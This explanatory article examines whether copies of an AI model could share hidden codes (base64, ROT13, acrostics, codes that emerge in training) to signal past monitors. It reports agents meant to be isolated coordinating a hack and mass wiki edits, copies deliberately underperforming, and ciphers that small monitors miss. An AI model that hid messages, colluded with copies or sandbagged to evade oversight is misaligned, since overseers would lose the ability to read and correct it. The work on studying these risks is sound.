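# Shared codes between AI copies: ciphers learned from training text and codes that emerge in reinforcement learning

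## What a shared code is and what AI copies have in common

A code lets one party put a meaning into text and another party recover it, but only if both use the same code. People usually agree on one in advance, with a codebook or a rule. Copies of an AI model may have no chance to do this. A copy is a separate running instance of a model, with its own conversation and no memory in common with the others. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026), a study of how such copies find each other, reports that developers now run hundreds or thousands of them at once. One copy may well read what another wrote, even though the two have never agreed on a code.

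Two copies of an AI may not need to agree on a code in advance. They may have learned the same ways of encoding a message from their shared training, much as two strangers who grew up in one country may both know Pig Latin. Or they may have learned a dozen possible codes, with no way to settle on the same one.

### Why it matters whether copies can signal

Some plans for keeping AI systems safe assume that copies cannot secretly signal to each other. One such plan concerns the Oracle, which in AI safety writing means a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a version that picks each answer from a limited list that people already believe to be safe. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for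 the first five bits and a second Oracle for the last five. Each half is safe by itself, but together they may form a message that leads its readers to release both systems. This risk arises if the designers can judge only the whole answer, and they can avoid it if they are able to check the first half before asking for the second.

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume a worst case in which the Oracles are arbitrarily intelligent and seek reward. They leave open how two Oracles would settle on the same dangerous message when each supplies only half of it, which is a small version of the shared code problem.

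In a second arrangement, one language model, the monitor, reviews what an AI agent does, what it writes while reasoning, or both. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor.) *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this practice as common. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that such monitors are now the main oversight of agents that work inside their companies. If the monitor and the agent are copies of one model, a phrase that looks harmless to a person could in principle serve as a signal to the monitor to let something pass.

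AI agents that developers meant to keep apart have already found ways to communicate. Tan and colleagues recount two incidents from 2026. In one, OpenAI agents that "were meant to be fully isolated from one another" used an internal package repository as a message board and organized a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, agents left about 17,000 edits on a public wiki. In their account, both incidents depended on a shared place to write. A code would go further because it could let copies signal to each other in the same text that an overseer is reading.

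### What training gives to every copy

A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Training adjusts these weights in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of existing text and picks up facts, styles and conventions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on chosen examples, some of which earlier models may have written. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, and training makes those that score well more likely.

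Many current models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read this text as well as the final result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend checking it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that the method is imperfect and that the opportunity to use it may be fragile. A code inside the reasoning would be one way to lose that opportunity, because the overseer could no longer understand all of the text.

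After training, every copy runs on the same weights, so all copies share what the model learned from its training text, including knowledge of ciphers and a tendency to use certain words. Copies differ in their context, which is the text a particular copy is working from, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. One copy cannot recall another's context. Even copies that start from identical text can write different things, because a model normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities.

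Tan and colleagues measured how much copies of a model agree on one small choice, the title of a wiki page. The copies took the same quiz, each with only some of the answers in its notes, and could share answers only through a wiki that had no search function or list of pages. To find another copy's note, a copy had to guess the page's exact title. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, put "Construction Employment Share" after the name of a US state in 76.4% of its first-round titles and "Construction Share" in the other 23.6%. The chance that two Gemma copies pick the same title is the sum of the squares of those shares, 0.764² + 0.236², or about 0.64. For two copies of Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model from Alibaba that spread its choices over more titles, the chance was 0.30. For a Gemma copy and a Qwen copy, it was 0.054.

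Tan and colleagues call the common element default salience, meaning what stands out to a copy from its prompt and weights before it has seen anything another copy did. The gap between 0.64 or 0.30 and 0.054 is good evidence that copies of one model share habits that another model lacks. It is weaker evidence about codes, because a page title is much easier to agree on than a way of hiding a message, and two Qwen copies still failed to agree on one seven times in ten. The copies also read the same instructions, apart from their private notes. An agent and its monitor read quite different instructions, so their habits probably overlap less.

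The tendency also appears beyond wiki titles. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared language models with people in coordination games and found that the models' choices were substantially more alike than people's, whether or not subjects had a reason to match each other.

### One word in three ciphers

In base64, a standard way of writing computer data in printable characters, the word "meet" becomes "bWVldA==". A computer stores the word as four bytes of eight bits each. The encoder splits the 24 bits of the first three letters into four groups of six, treats each group as a number from 0 to 63, and looks it up in a fixed table. Here the numbers are 27, 22, 21 and 37, which stand for b, W, V and l. The eight bits of the final t, padded with zeros to make twelve, give 29 and 0, which stand for d and A. Two equals signs mark the incomplete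 group.

ROT13 is simpler. It moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "meet" becomes "zrrg", and a second pass brings the word back.

The third way is an acrostic, which spells a word with first letters: *Most of the tests passed this morning. Everything in the login module still needs a review. Errors in the log look harmless. Tomorrow the team can merge the branch.*

Anyone familiar with base64 will recognize "bWVldA==" at a glance, and "zrrg" is plainly not English. The four sentences, however, could pass as an ordinary status update.

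Base64 also shows how strangers can share a code. Programmers had implemented it in slightly different ways, with different line lengths for instance, and *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) set out a common alphabet and common rules. Two programmers who follow it can write programs that read each other's output without ever speaking. A model that has learned base64 from its pretraining text gets the same benefit. The standard specifies how base64 works, but it gives two copies no reason to choose base64 over ROT13, or to look for a message in the first place.

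### Encoding, encryption and steganography

All three are known ciphers, in the loose sense that they are publicly documented encodings a model can learn from text. None of them protects a message from a reader who knows the method.

Encoding only changes the form of a message. Josefsson warns that base64 visually hides a password but "does not provide any computational confidentiality". He mentions users who accidentally reveal a password when they post a record of a network exchange, perhaps to show some other problem. ROT13 is traditionally called a cipher, but it offers no more protection than base64.

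Encryption adds a key, a piece of secret information without which the message stays unreadable even to someone who knows the method. It does not hide that there is a message. Chet Hosmer, who founded the non-profit Python Forensics, contrasted encryption with steganography in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He said encryption is easy to detect and difficult to break, whereas steganography conceals that any communication is taking place. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines steganography as communicating in a way that "hides the existence of the communication".

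By that definition the acrostic is steganography, but a weak form, because it hides the message only until an overseer thinks to check the first letters. If the overseer is a language model with training similar to the sender's, it has probably learned about acrostics from the same kind of text.

### Codes that nobody wrote down

An emergent code is a regular link between wording and hidden meaning that arises in training without anyone designing it, so unlike a known cipher, it would have no documentation. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a post on an AI alignment forum, sketches how this might happen. English has many ways of saying that one is hungry, such as "I could use a snack" or "My stomach is grumbling", and a human reader treats them as much the same. Suppose a model works through a problem in several steps, and only the first step includes a hint about the answer.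 The model's choice among similar phrasings is random at first, but some phrasings happen to appear together with the hint. Attempts in which later steps use those phrasings as a clue succeed slightly more often, and because training makes successful attempts more likely, it strengthens the link. According to the post, none of this requires a model that is trying to deceive anyone.

Training of this kind often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model's word probabilities. The sketch's author had suggested that hidden information would collect in variations of wording that the penalty does not cover, but one commenter replied that it covers all of them. If the original model was equally likely to write either hunger sentence and the trained model always writes the same one, that counts as drift. On the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the drift is one bit, which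 is also the most information a choice between two sentences can carry. The author then narrowed the claim, saying that the signal would settle where the original model was already unsure, because hiding it there would incur the smallest penalty and the extra drift would be hard to tell from the drift that comes with getting better at the task. The commenter still expected training to change the ideas in the text before its grammar, since grammar is the hardest thing to change in a model's writing.

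Another commenter asked why a model would hide anything, since a model that has a useful fact in the first step can just state it. This is a strong objection, because a hidden channel helps only where something blocks or punishes the open one. It also narrows the search for emergent codes, which are more likely where training rewards passing information on but penalizes doing so in plain words. The author ended by calling these empirical questions, which seems right.

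An emergent code would reach other copies by a different route from a known cipher. It would be stored in the model's weights, so every copy would have it, but a separately trained model might not. One commenter therefore proposed, as a defence, having separately trained models respond to each other's reasoning, which should make a common hidden protocol harder to form. The main difficulty for an overseer is that the code is undocumented, so there is no table for decoding the message. The text may also contain nothing odd that would prompt a search.

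### Four questions for the evidence

Copies of a model need more than the ability to read base64 to conspire in it. They must be able to both write and read the code accurately enough to carry a message. They might do this perfectly and still fail to agree on a code. Two copies with no chance to confer must pick the same one, which may depend on whether one option stands out to both of them (a focal point). The receiver must also realize that there is something to decode.

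A shared code need not be secret. Two copies that both settle on base64 have solved their coordination problem, but anyone who can run a decoder can read their messages. The codes that are easiest to agree on may be easy to read for the same reason, unless the copies also hold a key that the overseer lacks.

Shared codes also differ in how long they last. A code that two copies work out within one conversation may end with that conversation. One that reinforcement learning has put into the weights may disappear in the next round of training, or it may survive and pass to successor models that learn from the earlier model's outputs.

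## Theory: when copies could agree on a code without communicating

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people how they would meet someone in New York City without having arranged a time or place. One answer, recounted by the American Economic Association, was to wait under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. In a similar puzzle with a map, seven out of eight people met at the bridge, according to the writer Brian Colwell. Schelling called such a choice a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his words, "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key". A focal point need not be the best place to meet, as long as it stands out to both people.

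Two copies that want to exchange a hidden message face a similar problem, except that they must choose the same code instead of the same meeting place. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, treat this as a pure coordination game, in which the players have no conflicting interests and only need their choices to match. They suggest that a scheme could stand out because the prompt names it, because it is in files that both agents can open, because it is easy to find on the web, or because it is common in the training text. Of these sources, only the training text is shared by every copy, whatever its task.

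Players who cannot communicate can do better by choosing an option that stands out than one with a higher reward. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), a paper on AI agents that must work with partners they have never met, describes a game in which two players are rewarded only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and a tenth gives 0.9. If each player picks one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. If both pick the tenth, they get 0.9, and they can both settle on it without communicating because it is the only lever with that reward.

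ROT13 has a similar advantage. There are 25 ways to shift the alphabet, all equally easy to break, and two copies that each picked a shift at random would match one time in 25. But a shift of 13 is the only one that undoes itself, and programmers have given it a name. (Julius Caesar's shift of three is perhaps a rival.)

Research on this kind of coordination often studies a harder problem than copies would face. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) study players who have agreed on how to learn but not on what to call their options, so one player's "lever four" means nothing to the other. They prove that the earlier paper's method can fail there because it does not consistently break ties between equally good but incompatible strategies. An extra tie-breaking rule fixes this, but they point out that the field wanted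 to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking. Copies of one model already break ties the same way, because they use the same names for things and their weights contain the same arbitrary preferences.

### What each copy must expect of the other

Schelling's best-known example is a couple who lose each other in a department store. The husband should go to the second floor only if he expects his wife to go there, but she will go only if she expects him to, and so on. Common knowledge of where to meet would settle the matter. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone in a group knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each know that their instructor will be late, but each may believe she is the only one who knows until somebody says it aloud.

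Identical copies with identical prompts can agree without reasoning about each other. If each always writes the most probable next word, they will normally write the same thing. If they pick words at random, they still draw from the same probabilities. But this agreement doesn't help them send messages, because a sender must have something in its context that the receiver lacks. That difference in context can also change which code each copy picks. For example, an agent that has spent an hour on web server logs may have a lot of base64 in its context, while the monitor that reads its report has a page of instructions about suspicious behaviour.

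A copy could try to ignore its context and choose what a copy with no particular task would choose. This requires the model to predict its own choices, which is harder than acting on a habit. Longer reasoning may not help, since *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that it improved coordination.

The department store is also an easier case because both spouses know they have lost each other, whereas a copy reading an ordinary status update has no warning that a coordination game is under way.

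The economist Ariel Rubinstein used a story about e-mail to examine how sure two sides must be of each other to coordinate. Two friends want to eat together at whichever branch of a restaurant their favourite chef is working at that day. Branch A is the safe choice, because anyone who turns up at branch B alone has to pay a large parking fee. Only one friend learns where the chef is. If the chef is at B, that friend e-mails the other, whose computer automatically confirms receipt. The first friend's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a small chance of getting lost. Rubinstein proved that after any finite number of confirmations, two perfectly rational friends should still both go to A, as if they had never exchanged a message.

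The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that this result depends on common knowledge that both friends are rational. Without that assumption, a few messages can be enough. His reply also seems right for language models, since nobody knows them to be perfectly rational. An overseer should therefore take little comfort from copies' lack of common knowledge of a code.

They do need some confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker condition called common *p*-belief, in which each side believes something with probability at least *p*, believes with probability at least *p* that the other side does too, and so on. In the restaurant story, a person who goes to B gains 2 if the chef is there and loses 4 if not, so going is worthwhile only if 2*p* is greater than 4(1 − *p*), or *p* is more than two-thirds. A sender that stood to lose twice as much from a failed signal as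 it could gain from a successful one would need the same confidence in its receiver.

All this applies to a single attempt to agree on a code. Agents that interact repeatedly can develop one over time, as *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports.

### Measuring agreement

The coordination index is an estimate of the probability that two independently sampled agents make the same choice. If *n* agents each choose once, and *m* of them choose a particular option, the index is

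CI = sum of *m*(*m* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1),

with the sum taken over all the options. The top counts the pairs of agents that agree, and the bottom counts all the pairs.

Suppose that ten copies each write a plan for sending a hidden message. Five choose base64, three choose ROT13 and two choose acrostics. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of different plans, and the two plans use the same method in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of them, so the index is 28/90, or about 0.31. Squaring and adding the shares, as in the earlier example of wiki titles, would give 0.38, which is too high for such a small sample because it counts each plan as agreeing with itself.

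Copies that picked among these three codes at random would average an index of 0.33, slightly above the 0.31 here. Aharon and colleagues correct for chance agreement by multiplying the index by the number of options, so that 1 means no better than chance. Here the result is 0.93, which is no sign of a focal point. The correction is harder to apply to codes, since a copy does not choose from a fixed list. The uncorrected index is the relevant measure of whether a message gets through.

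The index depends on how much the leading option stands out and how closely the players follow salience. Rippin and colleagues give each option a salience score *S* and make the probability of choosing it proportional to exp(*C* × *S*), where *C* measures how hard the players try to coordinate. Suppose base64 scores 2 and the other two codes score 1 each. When *C* is 0, salience has no effect and two copies match 33% of the time. They match 42% of the time when *C* is 1 and 83% when it is 3. These figures assume that both copies have the same scores. Copies of one model come closer to that than almost any other pair of agents, but different prompts could still make their scores differ.

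Agreeing on the type of code may not be enough, because two copies may also have to agree on where the message sits in the text and how to mark its end. If they match on these with independent probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the probability of full agreement falls from 0.31 to 0.31 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.06. Rippin and colleagues estimate full agreement this way, multiplying the agreement rates for every detail a scheme needs. In their tests, agents often chose the same broad type of scheme but seldom matched on every detail.

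Such a product can be too low. Copies that favour the same code may also favour the same settings for it, so the details may not be independent. And if no two plans in a sample match on some detail, the product is zero, even though a larger sample might contain a match. Rippin and colleagues warn readers not to treat their zeros as conclusive.

The calculation also has both copies choosing at the same time, whereas a real receiver sees the message first. A copy that receives "bWVldA==" can recognize it as base64 without having predicted that the sender would use it. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes the related point that agents facing interchangeable options need a cue they can both observe, because removing their arbitrary habits does not determine which option to coordinate on. For a sender and a receiver, the message can serve as that cue, but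 the overseer can observe it too.

### The conflict between an obvious code and a secret one

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out a rule that cryptographers still follow: a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Base64, ROT13 and acrostics have no key, so they don't meet this standard. This is the main argument against the idea that copies could conspire using known ciphers, since whatever makes a code obvious to a copy also makes it obvious to an overseer that learned from the same text.

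The standard theory of steganography assumes that the parties already share a secret key, so it does not explain how copies could agree on a code without communicating. In its founding story, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. In the version in *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* (Schroeder de Witt, 2023), the prisoners know each other from committing a crime and were able to exchange a secret key beforehand. Copies of a model have had no such chance to exchange a key. Even Rippin and colleagues tell their agents that they share a secret key or have access to a public system for managing keys.

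Copies probably couldn't safely choose a key the way Schelling's strangers chose Grand Central, because an overseer can ask another copy which key it would think of first. In the example of the ten plans, a sender that chooses acrostics has a 20% chance that a single receiver chooses them too. An overseer who asks ten fresh copies and tests every code they name has an 89% chance of including acrostics (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A receiver that tried ten codes would do just as well, so extra searching helps both the receiver and the overseer. Adding options makes the task harder for both. If a message could be in any of 100 equally likely places, the overseer has 100 places to search, but two copies that each pick one will agree only 1% of the time.

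Two copies that want to hide a code from an overseer need something that stands out to them and to nobody else. This differs from a pure coordination game, in which the players only need to make the same choice. Schelling's strangers did not care who else knew about Grand Central, but two copies that agree on a code the overseer can read may be worse off than if they had never tried.

### How an overseer could still miss a known cipher

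Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure how much of a message's useful information is hidden from an overseer. They compare a receiver that knows the code with a sentinel, a trusted model that does not. Each attempts a task with and without the message, and the improvement measures how much information it can use. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives the share of the useful information that the sentinel cannot use.

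In one test they trained models to track a series of coin flips using code words, such as Sun or East for heads. The messages raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had learned only half of the code words gained 37 points, so the gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. The gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that had learned none of the code words, and about zero with one identical to the receiver. This measure of secrecy therefore depends on who is reading the message.

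That gives some support to the reply that an overseer may be a weaker model. Anwar and colleagues also took reasoning that helped a model solve problems, put it into ROT13, and gave it to a sentinel, Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model that had to answer immediately. (They first wrote the numbers out as words, since ROT13 doesn't change digits.) When every word was in ROT13, the sentinel got no benefit from the reasoning, even though ROT13 is one of the best-known ciphers. But because the sentinel had to answer immediately, the test is weaker evidence about readers with time to work on the text, and a developer can undo ROT13 with a few lines of code. In the coin-flip test, when the sentinel had more room to reason, the gap shrank and the sentinel more often worked out that Sun meant heads and Moon meant tails.

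An acrostic is harder to find because it could be almost anywhere. A program could take the first letter of every word, of every second word, and so on up to every fiftieth, starting from each possible position. That makes 1,275 ways to read a single text, which a computer can check easily. But if first letters were random, searching a 1,000-word text this way for 1,000 suspicious four-letter words would produce about a hundred false alarms. A receiver that knew where to look would avoid this problem, but one that knew only that there might be an acrostic somewhere would get as many false alarms as the overseer. Longer messages are easier for the overseer to detect, since a full sentence is very unlikely to appear by chance.

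The best reply is that an overseer must first suspect that a text hides a message. It may have millions of texts to check, nearly all of them innocent, while a receiver may have only a few to read. But the receiver also needs a reason to look, and without prior contact that reason has to come from the text or from the receiver's own habits. The overseer can notice anything odd in the text too. Known ciphers could therefore get past a careless, cheap or overworked overseer, but not one that stores the text and checks it properly later.

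A reader can understand some codes without suspecting that they exist. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then predict the decisions, which depended on the applicant's nationality. Training penalized any explicit mention of nationality and rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. The summaries conveyed the information through tone, which any competent reader could pick up. An untrained version of the model, given the same summaries, predicted the loan decisions just as accurately, at 88%.

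### Whether shared weights could serve as a key

Copies of a model share a set of weights that most readers lack, and these weights contain countless associations that nobody has written down. Suppose that, in one model, talk of rivers tends to go with "no" and talk of mountains with "yes". Another copy might pick up the hint, while an outsider would see only a description of landscape. Subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to a related model through apparently unrelated text, suggests that associations of this general kind exist. The weights would then serve as a key that the copies already had from training, so they would never have to agree on anything.

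Designers of hidden-message systems do not rely on a shared model alone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes systems in which the sender and receiver share both a language model and a prompt. One recent design, *HiTMS* (2026), also requires a secret key set up over a secure channel. The model cannot serve as the secret because, by Kerckhoffs's rule, the enemy may know the method, and the model is part of it. The need for a shared prompt is a second obstacle for copies, because the receiver in these systems has to reconstruct the exact word probabilities the sender used, and a different prompt would change them.

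*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) comes closer to treating a model as a key. It points out that if a model always gives the same output to the same prompt, agents with access to it could use that output as a shared secret, provided no one else can run the model. The paper also notes that GPT models may not give repeatable outputs even at the setting meant to remove randomness. That is a problem because an ordinary key works only if both sides have it exactly right. A loose association would tolerate some mismatch, since the receiver only has to favor the right meaning, but it would probably carry less information, and less reliably.

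Shared weights might therefore offer some secrecy against an outsider, although related models could still decode some of the messages. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaced pairs of letters, and found that readers based on GPT-4.1 had a smaller gap than readers based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that models from one family may partly decode each other's ciphers because they share tendencies, although stricter safeguards in the newer model could also explain the result.

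The argument fails against the developer, who holds the weights and can start another copy, give it the suspect text and see how it interprets the text. If the receiver's context matters, the developer can usually supply that too. Anyone can do the same with an open model. Copies also cannot replace this key once it has leaked, as people replace a stolen password, because only further training changes the weights.

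This defence could fail because the developer's reader is also a copy. It might understand a message and not report it, or respond to a hint without being able to explain why. Anwar and colleagues' approach deals with the second problem by measuring how much a message improves a reader's performance rather than relying on the reader's explanation. A developer could check whether a text helps a copy more than it helps an unrelated model of similar ability. However, the developer would have to know which task to test, and a copy could hide the difference by deliberately doing badly.

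To keep a secret from the developer itself, two copies would need a key that is not in the weights, such as a random number in a file that both can open and nobody monitors. But copies that share such a file can already communicate, and could use it to agree on a code.

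## Tests of cipher skill: which encodings models learn from pretraining

A model that can explain ROT13 may still be bad at using it. For two copies to exchange a message in a known cipher, one has to write in it and the other has to recognize and decode it. A model might also reason in a cipher, working through a problem in text that an overseer can't read at a glance. Researchers have tested these skills separately and found that models are much better at some than at others.

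### Decoding and how common a cipher is

GPT-4 could decode only a few of the 25 letter shifts, even though they all follow the same rule and a person who can decode one can decode the rest. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave it 100 English sentences in each shift, along with the size of the shift and an example. It decoded 82% of the sentences for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3, about half for a shift of 13 (ROT13), and less than 3% for every other shift.

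Those three shifts are also the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. People who explain ciphers often start with a shift of 1 or with Caesar's shift of 3, and people on web forums use ROT13, a shift of 13, to hide spoilers. ROT13 is about 60 times as common in C4 as a shift of 2, which GPT-4 decoded only 2% of the time. However, GPT-4 did worse on ROT13 than on the other two, even though ROT13 is by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of forum posts and explanations from C4. Still, it is hard to explain why GPT-4 found a shift of 3 easy and a shift of 2 nearly impossible except by how often each appeared in its training text.

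This weakness would have made it easier for copies of an older model to agree on a code. The model could hardly use any shift except the few it had seen most often, and those are probably also the ones it was most likely to choose.

GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent English. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Even in ROT13, its accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on sentences of unlikely words in scrambled order. This is a serious handicap for secret messages, which may well contain a name or password that the receiver could not have guessed. The receiver might misread the message and act on the wrong version.

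GPT-4 did better on shift ciphers when it worked through the letters one at a time. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested it on seven-letter words in all 25 shifts. Without written steps it scored zero on most shifts, and with them it averaged 32%. If errors in different letters were independent, 32% accuracy on whole words would mean about 85% accuracy on each letter.

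Accuracy fell as the shift moved from 1 or 25 toward the middle of the range, as if the model were counting forward or backward, whichever was shorter, and sometimes miscounting. But accuracy jumped at 13, even though that shift requires the longest count, which suggests that the model had partly memorized ROT13. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 was almost perfect, so arithmetic was not the difficulty.

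Reasoning training narrowed the gap between common and rare shifts. OpenAI's o1, trained with RL to reason before answering, was about as accurate on a shift of 12 as on ROT13 when the hidden sentence was ordinary. But McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 still did better on ROT13 when the sentence was less likely, and that it wrote far more reasoning to decode the rarer shift. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

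### What current models can decode

*CipherBank* (April 2025), a test of decryption, still found clear limits in both chat models and reasoning models. The best models have since overcome most of these limits, at least when they know the rule. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly gave models ten cipher puzzles, without tools, in the second half of August 2026. Each puzzle stated a rule and gave one encoded word, such as HOZBVW, which decodes to SLAYED with a reversed alphabet. Harder puzzles used a shift that changed with each letter's position, and some answers could contain deliberate misspellings to catch models that guessed.

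GPT-5.5 solved all of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99%, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95%, and Claude Opus 5 solved 85%. Small models did far worse. GPT-5.4 mini scored 11% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2%. Claude Fable 5 scored only 15%, but this is probably a poor measure of its skill with ciphers. The benchmark counts an answer as wrong if it comes with any extra text, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that Anthropic's models often added their reasoning.

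*Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) reports that GPT-4 got only 3.5% of maths problems right with Atbash, the reversed alphabet, as the encoding. GPT-4 could presumably describe Atbash, since the cipher is ancient and easy to look up.

How often a cipher appears in web text therefore no longer tightly limits whether the best models can decode it. This gives two copies more codes to choose from, but if a copy can use all 25 shifts and any number of invented rules, its abilities no longer narrow the choice the way they did for older models.

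The scores of GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that small models are still much worse at ciphers than larger ones. If a developer uses a small model as a cheap monitor, a stronger agent could write in a cipher that the monitor can't decode without a program that tries the standard ciphers.

An agent that can run code can encode and decode almost anything without error, whatever it learned in pretraining. But it has to run a program to do so, and the overseer may have a record of that.

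### Recognizing a cipher without a hint

These decoding tests gave the model the rule. A receiver that has not agreed on a code beforehand has to work out the rule itself, and may first have to notice that the message is encoded.

*Rashid* (2026) describes a hard version of this test. The researchers took text in languages including Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, used a fixed table to replace each letter with another, and asked GPT-5.1 to decipher the result and then translate it. For those four languages, the model consistently guessed that the original was English. Its translations scored 36 on a measure of overlap with the correct ones, compared with an expected score of about 61 if it had undone the cipher. The researchers attributed what success it had to the word meanings and example translations they had supplied.

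This is weak evidence about ROT13, because there are only 24 other letter shifts and the hidden text is usually English. It is better evidence about private alphabets, because there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to scramble 26 letters and a short message gives a receiver very little information about which one was used.

Models tend to guess certain shifts even when a text contains no clue. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models strings of random letters and measured which shift each model inferred had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model clearly favoured some over others, and the favourites differed between models. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one small shift, perhaps because of Caesar's shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its guesses more widely and favoured larger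 shifts. Copies of one of these models would therefore share a first guess, but a Gemma copy and a Llama copy often would not.

Base64 is much easier to spot, because ordinary prose never mixes capitals, small letters and digits in that way. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, suggests that models learn to recognize it early. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic examined a language model with a single layer, looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to one kind of input. They found several for base64, including one that responded mainly to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Even a model too small to hold a conversation had therefore learned to tell base64 with words in it from base64 without, though this doesn't show that it could decode the words.

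Even a model that can read base64 may not use what it reads. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* found that, of the encodings it tested, base64 and a Caesar shift worked best for giving text to a model. In one of its examples, a model got a maths problem wrong when the necessary information was in base64. In another, the model did not act on malicious instructions in base64, which is the purpose of the defence. Stronger models may well be better at solving such problems, but also more likely to follow the malicious instructions.

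### Writing in a cipher

In 2023 GPT-4 was much worse at writing ROT13 than at reading it. McCoy and colleagues found that it correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences but correctly decoded 51%. A likely reason is that knowledge of English helps a model work out the words when decoding, but doesn't help it produce ROT13 text such as "Jryy, vg jnf abg rknpgyl cynaarq".

Pig Latin allows a finer comparison because it has several versions. Everyone moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "-ay", but a word that starts with a vowel may get "-way", "-ay", "-yay" or "-hay". GPT-4's accuracy when writing Pig Latin was 42% for common versions and 23% for rare ones. The version made little difference when it read Pig Latin, since a reader can strip off an unfamiliar ending. A sender therefore depends more on a cipher's usual form than a receiver does, and the two could probably still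 understand each other if they had learned slightly different versions. Small differences matter more in ROT13, where a receiver that shifts letters by 12 places instead of 13 gets nonsense.

GPT-4 is an old model, and current models probably write ciphers much better. However, the *GardenBench* puzzles test only decoding, so their scores are at best indirect evidence of how well a model writes ciphers.

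### Acrostics and other codes that depend on position

Models have become better at reading codes that depend on position, as they have with letter shifts. GPT-4 could join the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time but the second letters only 3% of the time. It could spell almost any common word when asked, so it knew the letters but lacked practice at the task. A year later, o1 scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters. A reasoning model can now be expected to read such a code if it knows which letters to collect.

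Writing an acrostic is harder, because the text has to make sense and also have the right letters in the right places. A language model writes from left to right and can't go back to change a word. This is a mild constraint when the message is spelled out by the first letter of each sentence, since there are many ways to begin a sentence in English. If the message is in every fifth word, the model has to keep count while writing sentences in which a suitable word fits at that position. GPT-4 was poor at counting. In one test, it said that a list of 29 letters had 30, a number that is more common in text.

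A model could write an acrostic more easily by planning it in its chain of thought, but an overseer who reads the chain of thought would see the plan. To hide the acrostic, the model would have to plan it without writing the plan down. Models are getting better at this kind of unwritten reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any steps. The hardest would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models solved would take about 6. Planning an acrostic is a different task, but a model that can solve such problems without written steps can probably also choose a few opening words in advance.

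Acrostics also need a lot of text to carry a short message. Spelling out "The build is broken" takes 16 sentences, one for each letter, which is long for a status update. Two copies could use a single letter or word instead, but they would have to agree on what it meant.

### Reasoning in ROT13

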